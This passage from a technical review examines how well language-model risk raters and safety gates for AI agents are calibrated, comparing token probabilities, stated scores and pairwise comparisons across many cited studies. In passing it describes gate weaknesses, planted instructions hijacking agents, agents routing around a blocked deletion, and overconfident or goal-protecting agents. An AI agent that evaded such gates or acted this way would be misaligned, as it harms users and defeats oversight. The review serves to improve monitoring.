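If both labels are equally common, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) is the probability that the text is unsafe. Every word contributes to this score, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence than when a guard predicts only one label token. The ECE fell to 0.088, although the new guard also differs from Qwen3Guard in its underlying model and training data.

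In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tried the same reversal on true and false statements in eight languages. The table shows averages across the languages.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.339 | 0.591 | 0.379 |
| "True" compared with "False" | 0.206 | 0.694 | 0.269 |
| Statement's probability under each label | 0.115 | 0.689 | 0.241 |

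Comparing the two labels clearly helped, and the reversal further improved calibration but not the ranking. A rater that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and only the reversed score beat that, by a small margin.

### When the rater reasons before answering

If a rater writes out its reasoning before giving a label, the label's probability depends on that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leads towards danger in 60% of runs, and the rater then gives `high_risk` a probability of 99%. In the other 40%, the reasoning leads towards safety and the rater gives `high_risk` a probability of 2%. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.602, but any single run would show either 99% or 2%. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) avoids token probabilities for reasoning models partly for this reason, and asks the models to state numbers instead.

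Reasoning also pushes the scores towards the ends of the scale. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to classify texts as safe or unsafe and measured how many unsafe texts it caught when false alarms were limited to 1%. It caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. The scores for whole test sets were more extreme with reasoning. In one example from the untrained version, the probability that a safe text was "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Such examples are weak evidence alone, because Chegini and colleagues traced only cases that ended as false alarms, where the probability had to end up high.

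For some guards, the reasoning apparently doesn't decide the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that generating the reasoning again changed only 2.5% of a guard's verdicts on text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) used a small classifier to read the verdict from a guard's internal activations, and the classifier's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Reasoning could still make the scores more extreme, since a probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.99 without changing the verdict. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would treat those two scores differently.

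Chegini and colleagues tested whether models could detect answers that were unfaithful to their sources, and found that averaging the token scores from runs with and without reasoning helped. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unfaithful answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% using the average of the two scores. Reasoning can therefore be worthwhile on tasks where it prevents enough false alarms.

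### Access, wording and long numbers

Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Other interfaces now return probabilities for fewer of the most probable tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the top 20, so *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list. An operator who runs an open-weight model can read every probability.

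Token probabilities are no more stable under rewording than written verdicts. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) had seven models judge the safety of images and text using 15 wordings of the same instructions. The labels stayed the same, but the probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. With a typical wording, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, and on a measure that heavily penalises confident errors, every model scored worse on both test sets than if it had always answered 0.5. Averaging over all 15 wordings improved the scores, and averaging over three usually gave about 60% of that improvement.

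Scores with more than one digit can also be a problem, because some models write 70 as a single token and others as a 7 followed by a 0. In the second case, a first token of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 could be the start of 1, 10, 15 or 100, so its probability does not belong to any one score. A scale of single digits avoids this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead writes "0." for the model and averages over the possible next digits, counting a 7 as 0.75, the middle of its range. But the lowest possible score is then 0.05, so a gate using these scores with the threshold of about 0.02 derived from Turan's penalties would stop every action unless it also read a second digit.

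If the rater reasons first, the software also has to find the digit that is the score, because the reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". A tight output limit can leave no score to read. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), reasoning models limited to 16 tokens used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. A gate should stop the action if the score is missing.

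### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

An operator without access to token probabilities can estimate them by running the rater repeatedly at temperature 1 and counting how often it gives each answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) does this with ten samples for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the expected score. For the branch deletion with an expected score of 5.2, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.7. Rare high scores are also easy to miss. If the rater gives a 9 in 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance that ten runs will include no 9s. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates how likely a model is to give an unsafe response, uses 128 samples as its reference, far too many for a gate to take before each action.

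When a rater reasons before giving a rating, averaging ratings sampled over several runs covers the different conclusions it might reach, because each run contains new reasoning. But the label probability from one run reflects only that run's reasoning. If the probabilities are available, averaging them over a few runs combines the benefits of both methods.

### Which score to use for agent actions

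*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), the nearest thing to a calibration test on agent actions, tests estimates of whether a tool call is correct rather than how risky it is. One such estimate multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the call. For three Llama 3 models from 2024, a version of ECE without bins ranged from 0.18 to 0.31 for this estimate. When a correct call gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, an agent that relied on these raw probabilities lost an average of 0.3 to 1.5 points per task, while one that never acted would have lost nothing. Token probabilities measure how sure the agent is of what it is writing, so, like a self-rating, they may give no warning when the agent has misread the request.

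Results from text may not carry over to actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a guard model for text, caught 85% of a hand-picked set of violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

The evidence favours token probabilities for ranking actions, especially when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. They are preferably read before the model does any reasoning. Neither raw score is reliable for estimating the probability of harm. Stated numbers from instruction-tuned models were often closer in the census study, but later comparisons disagree. No published study appears to compare the two kinds of score on the same proposed agent actions. A developer with an open-weight rater and some labelled actions could easily make this comparison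 by asking for a label and a number in the same prompt, as Chegini and colleagues did, and also recording the label's probability.

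## Is it better to compare actions than to rate each one?

Written numbers and token-probability scores usually come from a prompt about a single action. A developer can instead show the rater two actions and ask which is riskier, a method called pairwise comparison. The rater then only has to recognise that deleting the remote branches is riskier than listing them, without deciding what a score of 45 means.

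*HarmProfile* (2026) includes a typical comparison prompt, though for text rather than actions. GPT-4o-mini reads two answers to harmful requests of the same type and judges which answer is more harmful, replying "A", "B" or "tie".

Comparisons cancel out a rater's overall harshness. A model that adds 10 points to every action's risk score adds them to both actions in a pair, so it still picks the same one as riskier. An operator could therefore pool comparisons from several models without first correcting for how harsh each one is. But a model that overestimates the risk of one particular action will still rank that action too high.

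### From comparisons to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns many comparisons into one value per action. It gives each action *i* a risk value *v*ᵢ and assumes that

P(the rater judges *i* riskier than *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two values. If the values are equal, the rater picks each action half the time. With a difference of 1.1, it picks the riskier action 75% of the time, and with a difference of 2.2, 90% of the time. Software finds the values that best fit all the verdicts.

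*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) fitted this model to comparisons of harmful actions an agent might take. The 18 actions ranged from sending a meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Four reference outcomes brought the total to 22 items, or 231 pairs. Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024, compared every pair in five wordings and both orders.

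One value per item summarised these judgements almost perfectly. The fitted order agreed with the model's preference in 98% of pairs and predicted 96% of the pairs left out of the fit. Dropping any one wording barely changed the ranking. But these results come from a single, older model. Each description also named the harm, whereas a gate's rater has to work it out from a command. The prompts asked which action was worse or more harmful, so the scale measures the size of the harm and not its likelihood.

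### Why a ranking has no cut-off

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between values. If an operator adds 5 to every value, all the predicted comparisons stay the same, so comparisons can't show which values are right. Jaipersaud and Creager, like most users of the model, choose the values that average zero. Zero is then the average for whatever actions the rater compared. Some actions in a set of 20 file reads would have values above zero, and some in a set of 20 disk wipes would have values below it.

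Comparisons alone can rank actions by risk, but they don't establish how risky an action must be for a gate to stop it. The operator can set that threshold using anchor actions, whose correct treatment is already known.

Suppose the operator knows that deleting `node_modules` is harmless and gives this anchor a value of 0. The other anchor is wiping a colleague's only copy of a project, which the gate should stop. The rater judges the wipe riskier than the `node_modules` deletion 90% of the time, so the wipe has a value of 2.2. The rater then judges the remote-branch deletion riskier than the harmless anchor 75% of the time, which gives 0 + 1.1 = 1.1, and riskier than the wipe 25% of the time, which gives 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1. Estimates from real verdicts would not match this closely, and the software would fit a compromise value.

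These two anchors show only that the cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 2.2, and the branch deletion is exactly in the middle. A third anchor can settle the question:

- If an action that should be stopped has a value of 0.8, the cut-off can be no higher than 0.8, and the gate stops the branch deletion.
- If a harmless action has a value of 1.5, the cut-off must be above 1.5, and the gate runs the deletion.

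The most useful anchors are borderline cases, which are also the hardest to label. Adding 5 to every value doesn't change which actions fall above the cut-off, because the anchors and the cut-off move too. But the values are still not probabilities of harm. The 75% is the chance that the rater calls the branch deletion riskier than one other action.

Jaipersaud and Creager used four reference outcomes that work a little like anchors: a ten-minute wait, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and 100 deaths. An operator could stop any action that the model ranks as worse than the loss of a month's income. The operator would be deciding how much damage is acceptable, since nobody labelled the reference outcomes as things to allow or block.

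Researchers can also measure a rater's harshness using items whose positions on a scale are already known. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used human annotations to place online comments on a hate-speech scale, then held those positions fixed to estimate how harshly language models rated the same comments. All the models were more likely than the median human annotator to call a given comment hateful, though the more capable models tended to be less harsh than the others.

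### How many comparisons it takes

Comparing every pair in a set of *n* actions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 actions, that is 190 comparisons, or 380 if the rater sees each pair in both orders, while rating each action once takes 20 calls. For 1,000 actions, there are 499,500 pairs to compare.

A rater doesn't need to compare every pair in a large set, because the Bradley-Terry model can link two actions through others that were compared with both. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several models vote on pairs of cases. One of the questions was how harmful a particular person would find a request to an AI assistant. They updated the values with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. In an auxiliary test, about 50 to 60 comparisons per item were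 effective. At 50 comparisons per action, a log of 1,000 actions would take 25,000 comparisons, about a twentieth of all possible pairs. With 20 actions, this approach saves nothing, because each action can be paired with only 19 others.

Another design is best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four items at a time and picks the most and the least extreme. Each answer gives the order of five of the six pairs in the group. The human annotators in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) gave 718 such answers to grade how intense praise was. If the rater is a language model, showing four items together could bring back the order effects that occur in rated lists.

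### Reversed preferences and broken orderings

A prompt that compares two actions also has to put one of them first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test of how much that order matters and whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. For each of 650 questions, a model compared the quality of six answers, judging all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality.

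A pair counts as a mismatch if the two orders give different results, including a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For each question, SAGE also counts the minimum number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A model that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has no consistent ranking, even if its verdict on each pair is the same in both orders.

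| Judge | Mismatched pairs, easy | Mismatched pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 22% | 57% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Human annotators | 15% | 33% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The human figures come from 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures measure disagreement between people, not one person's inconsistency. On safety questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mismatch rate was 10% in the easy version and 27% in the hard one.

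Circular preferences account for few of the changes needed to make the models' verdicts consistent. Every mismatched pair needs at least one change, because its two verdicts can't both be right. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had mismatches on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 per question, and needed 4.1 changes. For all four models in the table, mismatches account for more than 90% of the changes needed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested for circular preferences directly and found them in 7.6% of samples for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for Llama 3 8B, both 2024 models.

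The effect of order is therefore the main thing to fix. In a separate sample of 1,120 pairs, reversing the two answers produced a mismatch 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these mismatches are random variation. Asking in both orders and averaging cancels a steady preference for one position, but requires a second call. Feng and colleagues also had models write a rubric once per question and apply it to every pair, which cut mismatches by 16%. A gate's written rules may already provide some of that benefit.

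Verdicts on near-equal items can vary without being wrong. If two actions are equally risky, repeated comparisons should split evenly between them, and the Bradley-Terry model then gives them the same value. The danger is asking once and treating the answer as firm. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, the average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models named winners when they had to choose.

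### Comparisons against ratings

Comparisons can recover distinctions that a rater loses when it gives many items the same number. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. It tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would make over random choice, while choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5's comparisons picked that answer in 78.5% of the cases where they named a winner.

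This advantage did not extend to every task. In a test that also accounted for the tokens used, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini did worse at picking the best of four answers when they compared all the pairs than when they scored the answers.

Token probabilities can recover the same distinctions without comparing pairs. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models from 2024 grade political texts, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Comparisons did better than the scores the models wrote, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, did as well as comparisons or better. For Qwen2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt, rank correlations with human judgements on the three tasks were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the averaged scores, and 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for comparisons.

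A strong rater may not need comparisons either. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) checked models' predictions of how hard exam questions were against examinees' actual results. Among open-weight models, comparisons predicted difficulty better than ratings did. The best predictions, which combined comparisons with other information, had rank correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 on two exams. Claude Opus 5 achieved 0.443 and 0.488 by rating each question directly, once.

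There is less evidence on harm. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), language models ranked the answers of three small models by harmfulness, and their rankings were more similar to each other than to those of student annotators. Ranking items does not remove errors that models share.

The two methods can also disagree sharply within one model. On SAGE's easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and head-to-head preferences favored the same answer in 72% to 80% of pairs in most categories, but in only 34% of pairs on safety questions. One possible reason is that acceptable answers to a safety question often get the same score, so the scores favor neither.

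The strongest argument for rating each action separately is that irrelevant features sway comparisons more than ratings. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and found which one a model preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and told it not to change the facts. Across four open-weight models from 2024, the rewritten answer won about 35% of direct comparisons. When the models scored each answer separately, the preference flipped in about 9% of cases.

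Part of that robustness comes from coarse scoring. In another test, where both answers followed all the instructions, separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of pairs, while direct comparisons produced a tie for 2% to 7%. A scorer that gives most answers the same number will miss changes of tone, but it will also miss small differences that matter, as GPT-5's scores did. Direct comparisons magnify both kinds of difference. In a test with answers that broke one or two instructions, an assertive tone made two larger models choose the correct answer much less often in direct comparisons but hardly affected the scores they gave.

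None of these studies compared the two methods on proposed agent actions. If the results carry over, an agent that describes one option confidently could change which option looks safest. That is another reason to withhold the agent's own account from the rater.

### Choosing, auditing and gating

Comparisons are best suited to choosing among candidate actions. An agent with three ways to clean up a repository needs three comparisons, or six if each pair is shown in both orders. If it rated each action separately, a tie between the written scores would leave it to pick at random. But the least risky candidate may still be too dangerous, for example if all three would wipe the disk. The agent could add a safe option to the list, such as asking the user, or the gate could check the winner separately.

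Comparisons also work well for auditing a rater, because nobody is waiting for the result and the compute costs little. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of 19,500 judgements costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model and takes under an hour. An auditor needs no labels to find mismatches and circles, though a rater with neither can still be wrong. An auditor could also use comparisons to test surprising ratings, for example by asking directly whether the disguised credential thefts in Anthropic's survey are less risky than the bug fixes.

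Comparison is least suited to gating one action at a time. A lone action can only be compared with anchors, and using ten anchors in both orders would add 20 model calls to every tool call. A binary search through 15 anchors sorted by risk would take four comparisons, or eight calls. The gate could save more calls by using only the anchors just above and below the cut-off. But an action near the cut-off would be close in risk to those anchors, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself a quarter of the time on close pairs.

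Shi and colleagues avoid the extra calls by training a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce the order found by comparisons. The model then scores a new case in one pass by averaging over digit probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of how harmful individual people found a request were off by 0.166 on average, compared with 0.203 for a model of the same size and family that had only seen examples in its prompt. That gap could come from training in general rather than from comparisons. Licht and colleagues isolated the effect of comparisons by training the same small model on pairs and on scores, and found that it needed fewer examples when trained on pairs. A gate could use such a model with little computation, but because the training preserves only the order, the operator would still have to set the threshold with labelled actions.

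## Do ratings track how often harm occurs?

To check whether a rater is calibrated, an operator needs records of its ratings and of the harm that followed. The ratings are easy to collect, but harm from agents' actions is rare, often delayed, and sometimes never noticed. Researchers therefore measure substitutes for harm, and a rater can do well on one substitute and badly on another.

### What can stand in for harm

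The most direct substitute for observed outcomes is a person's judgement. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks for phone-operating agents, with human annotators marking the harmful steps in the harmful tasks. Labels like these can cover actions that never ran. But an annotator usually predicts harm from much the same record that the rater reads, so a rater can match the labels perfectly by making the same mistakes as the annotators. A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure frequency. If deleting old branches loses somebody's work one time in ten, an annotator still has to label it either harmful or harmless.

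Some human labels begin as a model's suggestions. Where the datasets behind *DreamGuard* (2026) lacked reliable labels for single steps, GPT-5.1 proposed the first hazardous step in each run and two people reviewed its choice. The reviewers could see what happened after the action, and their instructions required a concrete hazard, not only an action that looked unsafe. The model's answer may still have influenced them.

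Researchers can study dangerous actions safely by having a language model or a simulator generate the results, but how often harm follows then depends on that model or simulator. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated 20 sets of 120,000 agent actions and drew each action's chance of failure from distributions they had chosen. A correction fitted on simulated cases cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a noisy risk score by 94.5%. The test included no language-model ratings, and the paper states that its results don't establish how the system would perform in deployment.

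Outcomes that a program can check are more objective, such as whether a patch passes its tests, as in the study by Kudum and colleagues, or whether a customer's booking is correct after an agent changes it. However, these checks measure task success rather than harm, and an agent can fail a task without hurting anyone.

Incident logs record real harm but usually omit harmless actions, so they can show how agents go wrong but not how often. For example, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 18 incidents from METR's own capability tests and 24 from public sources. Models sometimes classify the incidents, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared a model's classifications with a human consensus on only 10 reports. If a model also decides how severe each incident was, using the log to check another model's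 risk ratings is partly circular.

### Blocked actions have no outcomes

In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, a blocked action never runs, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. Any gate that blocks actions works roughly like this, so nobody finds out what the blocked actions would have done.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. The gate stops 50, and 5 of the 950 that run do harm. The operator can calculate the harm rate among the actions that ran, about 0.5%, but not the gate's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it let through. The miss rate is 5/(5 + *x*), where *x* is the number of stopped actions that would have done harm, and the log doesn't show *x*. The miss rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 50 would have done harm, to 100%, if none would have and every stop was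 a false alarm. Stopping actions therefore prevents the operator from collecting some of the data needed to check the gate, especially for actions with the highest ratings.

Having a person review the stopped actions reveals the outcomes of only those the person approves. These are the actions that looked safe, so their outcomes understate the danger of the whole group.

Blocking an action also changes what happens next. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) therefore follows runs past the gate's decision to see whether the user still gets what they authorised. After a blocked branch deletion, an agent might ask the programmer, give up, or delete the branches some other way. If it deletes them another way, the log shows lost branches even though the gate blocked the first attempt.

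Other safeguards also hide outcomes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one set of stress tests in which Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but only 41% took effect because the environment stopped the rest. A rater that gave those attempts a high probability of harm would look too harsh as long as the safeguard was in place.

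An operator can recover some of these outcomes by running the rater in shadow mode, where it rates every action but the gate stops nothing. Shadow mode is acceptable only if the possible damage is small or other safeguards remain in place. The operator can also run the same tasks with and without the gate in a test environment. *AgentGuard* (2026) did this for 300 runs of a coding agent. Reviewers found that its rules made 129 runs safer, but 55 runs lost some legitimate work, and in 7 the guarded agent did something unsafe that the unguarded one had not.

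A gate could also let through a random 1 in 20 of the actions it would otherwise stop. Each harm that resulted would then represent about 20 that would occur if all those actions went through. Nobody would do this with disk wipes, so the ratings for the most destructive actions would remain untested.

### Knowing about a risk and noticing it

Asking a model about risks in general avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but it tests something different. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, whose five-label rubric appeared earlier, compares three ways of testing the same models on the same dangers. The nine models are from mid-2023 to early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

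The cases came from ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model emulates the results of tool calls. Agents produced 934 runs, and a model picked out 524 that contained risky actions. Removing duplicates and filtering by hand left 328. Each became three tests:

- In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary of the situation and the action, and said whether the action was risky. In one summary, a user with a nearly full disk asked for more space, and the agent deleted files without verifying their importance.
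- In the identification test, the model answered the same question after reading the full record of the run, including the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results.
- In the execution test, the model took over the run just before the risky action and continued it. It passed if another model gave what it did next the top safety score.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
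|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Average of all nine | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

Every model passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests but at most 26% of the execution tests. The abstract gives the drop from knowledge to identification as more than 23 points, but the averages in the results table differ by 21.

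The summaries probably explain much of that drop. A model given the phrase "without verifying their importance" has already been told the mistake, whereas a model reading the full record has to notice that a check is missing. Because all 328 cases were risky, a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on both of the first two tests. Neither test measures false alarms, so they don't show whether a model can tell risky actions from harmless ones. The execution figures also don't show how often agents act safely in general, since the cases were chosen because an agent had already done something risky in them.

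Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about ratings of actions described in the abstract. If a model answers sensibly when a developer asks how risky it is to delete branches that colleagues share, that is weak evidence that it will give a high rating to a real tool call in which a search pattern happens to match those branches. A developer should test the rater on the same kind of record it will receive from the gate.

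The study also used the gap to improve the agents. A second copy of the agent's model acted as a critic, reviewing each proposed action using a short summary of the run. This raised the average pass rate on the execution test across eight models from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% for safety instructions alone. In one example, the critic flagged a date range when given the full record, but when given the summary it flagged that the agent was about to send financial data without the user's consent. A gate could summarise actions in the same way, as long as the acting agent doesn't write the summary and the summary keeps the detail that makes the action dangerous.

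### Forecasting benchmark results

Models can give well-calibrated estimates under favourable conditions. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a quantity separately, read a summary of each other's reasons and revise their estimates. They replaced the experts with copies of one language model, each given a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

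The accuracy test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. The researchers hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others, and averaged five personas' estimates of the hidden result from a single round. The panel was therefore estimating how often an agent solves security tasks, not how often an action does harm.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an expected calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, whereas the mean of the other agents' results would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two open-weight models did about as well.

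The panels needed to know which agents they were estimating. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Negative correlations can arise when a panel knows nothing about the agent it is estimating. Its best guess is then close to the average of the other agents, which is slightly lower when the agent being estimated is a strong one.

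Rating one action is harder than predicting a benchmark success rate. A success rate is an average over at least 40 tasks, so luck on single tasks largely cancels out, while a single action either does harm or doesn't. The panel could also use the other agents' results to estimate roughly where the answer should lie. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A gate's rater rarely has comparable results to work from, such as the known harm rates of 20 similar commands.

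The panels' uncertainty estimates were also worse. Each persona gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

A similar method might help estimate harm rates for whole classes of actions, such as the share of remote-branch deletions that lose work. A gate could start from that share and adjust it for the particular call. The question would need careful wording. In a separate exercise on ransomware, most of the personas misread what a payment figure referred to, and their estimates were too low until Lorenz and Fritz rewrote the question.

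### Agents' confidence in their own success

There is more evidence on whether agents can predict their own failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

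Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than their predecessors. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, using Princeton's results page for each model. Princeton subtracts the ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, but the table shows the original values, where lower is better.

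| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| ECE | 0.272 | 0.110 |
| AUROC | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.305 | 0.156 |
| Brier score if confidence always equalled the success rate | 0.239 | 0.163 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The fifth row follows from the success rates. GPT-5.2's confidence scored worse than a constant guess equal to its success rate would have, and GPT-5.5's scored only slightly better than the equivalent guess. Much of the improvement in the Brier score therefore comes from GPT-5.5 solving more tasks.

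Failure is a poor substitute for harm, as the last row shows. GPT-5.5 failed about half as often as GPT-5.2 but broke the airline's rules about equally often, and with so few tasks the small difference in violations could be chance. The rules included checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount, and a language model judged whether they were broken. An agent that wrongly tells a customer it can't help has failed but done little damage, while one that makes the requested change without checking who is asking may pass the benchmark's test and still expose someone's booking. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) therefore scored correct and safe execution separately in 12 office and customer-support tasks that tested for data leaks. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

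Agents can also be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. If the same holds for risk, prompts for self-ratings should ask the agent what could go wrong with an action rather than whether it is safe.

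Even a good forecast of task success wouldn't identify which action a gate should stop. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state its confidence with every action, but scores that confidence against the success of the whole task, because several different next steps may be right. An agent could have low confidence while deleting branches only because it expects a later step to fail.

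### How many harm-free runs are enough?

Suppose an operator wants to show that actions with a certain rating do harm less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So the operator needs 299 harm-free runs. If one run causes harm, the requirement rises to 473. Lower rates take proportionally more runs to rule out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harm-free runs. The action that could destroy 1,000 hours of work had a threshold of about 0.001 (0.1%), so a gate that allowed such actions because they were rated low would need about that many runs as evidence.

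These numbers apply to one group of actions, so to establish the same limit separately for actions rated 5, 10 and 15, the operator needs about 300 harm-free runs of each. The runs also have to be independent, and twenty file reads in one session are closer to one observation than to twenty. In the *CASEL* simulation, the researchers kept only one action from each run when they tested their statistical guarantee. Even with 40,000 such records, the method couldn't certify that average severity-weighted harm was below 1.4%, although it was actually below 0.5%. The method used a bound that holds for any distribution of losses and doesn't get tighter when harm is rare.

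### Ratings and real damage

No published study appears to compare language models' risk ratings of actions that agents carried out with the damage that followed. The closest evidence comes from companies that rate changes to their code and record which changes cause incidents.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,980 code changes from Amazon's Prime Video. Engineers' incident reports identified 149 of these changes as having caused incidents. The model saw each change with its description, some measurements of the code, and six labelled examples, then classified the change as risky or safe. It flagged 78% of the changes that had caused incidents, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged had caused one. These figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the changes that had not caused incidents, and that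 about 1.5% of the changes it called safe had caused one.

The verdicts did track harm, since a flagged change was about ten times as likely to have caused an incident as an unflagged one. But only about one in six flagged changes had caused an incident. A conventional classifier trained on labelled changes did much better. It caught 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of its flags were correct. The study can't test calibration because Claude gave verdicts, not probabilities. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been correct, since not every faulty change led to a report.

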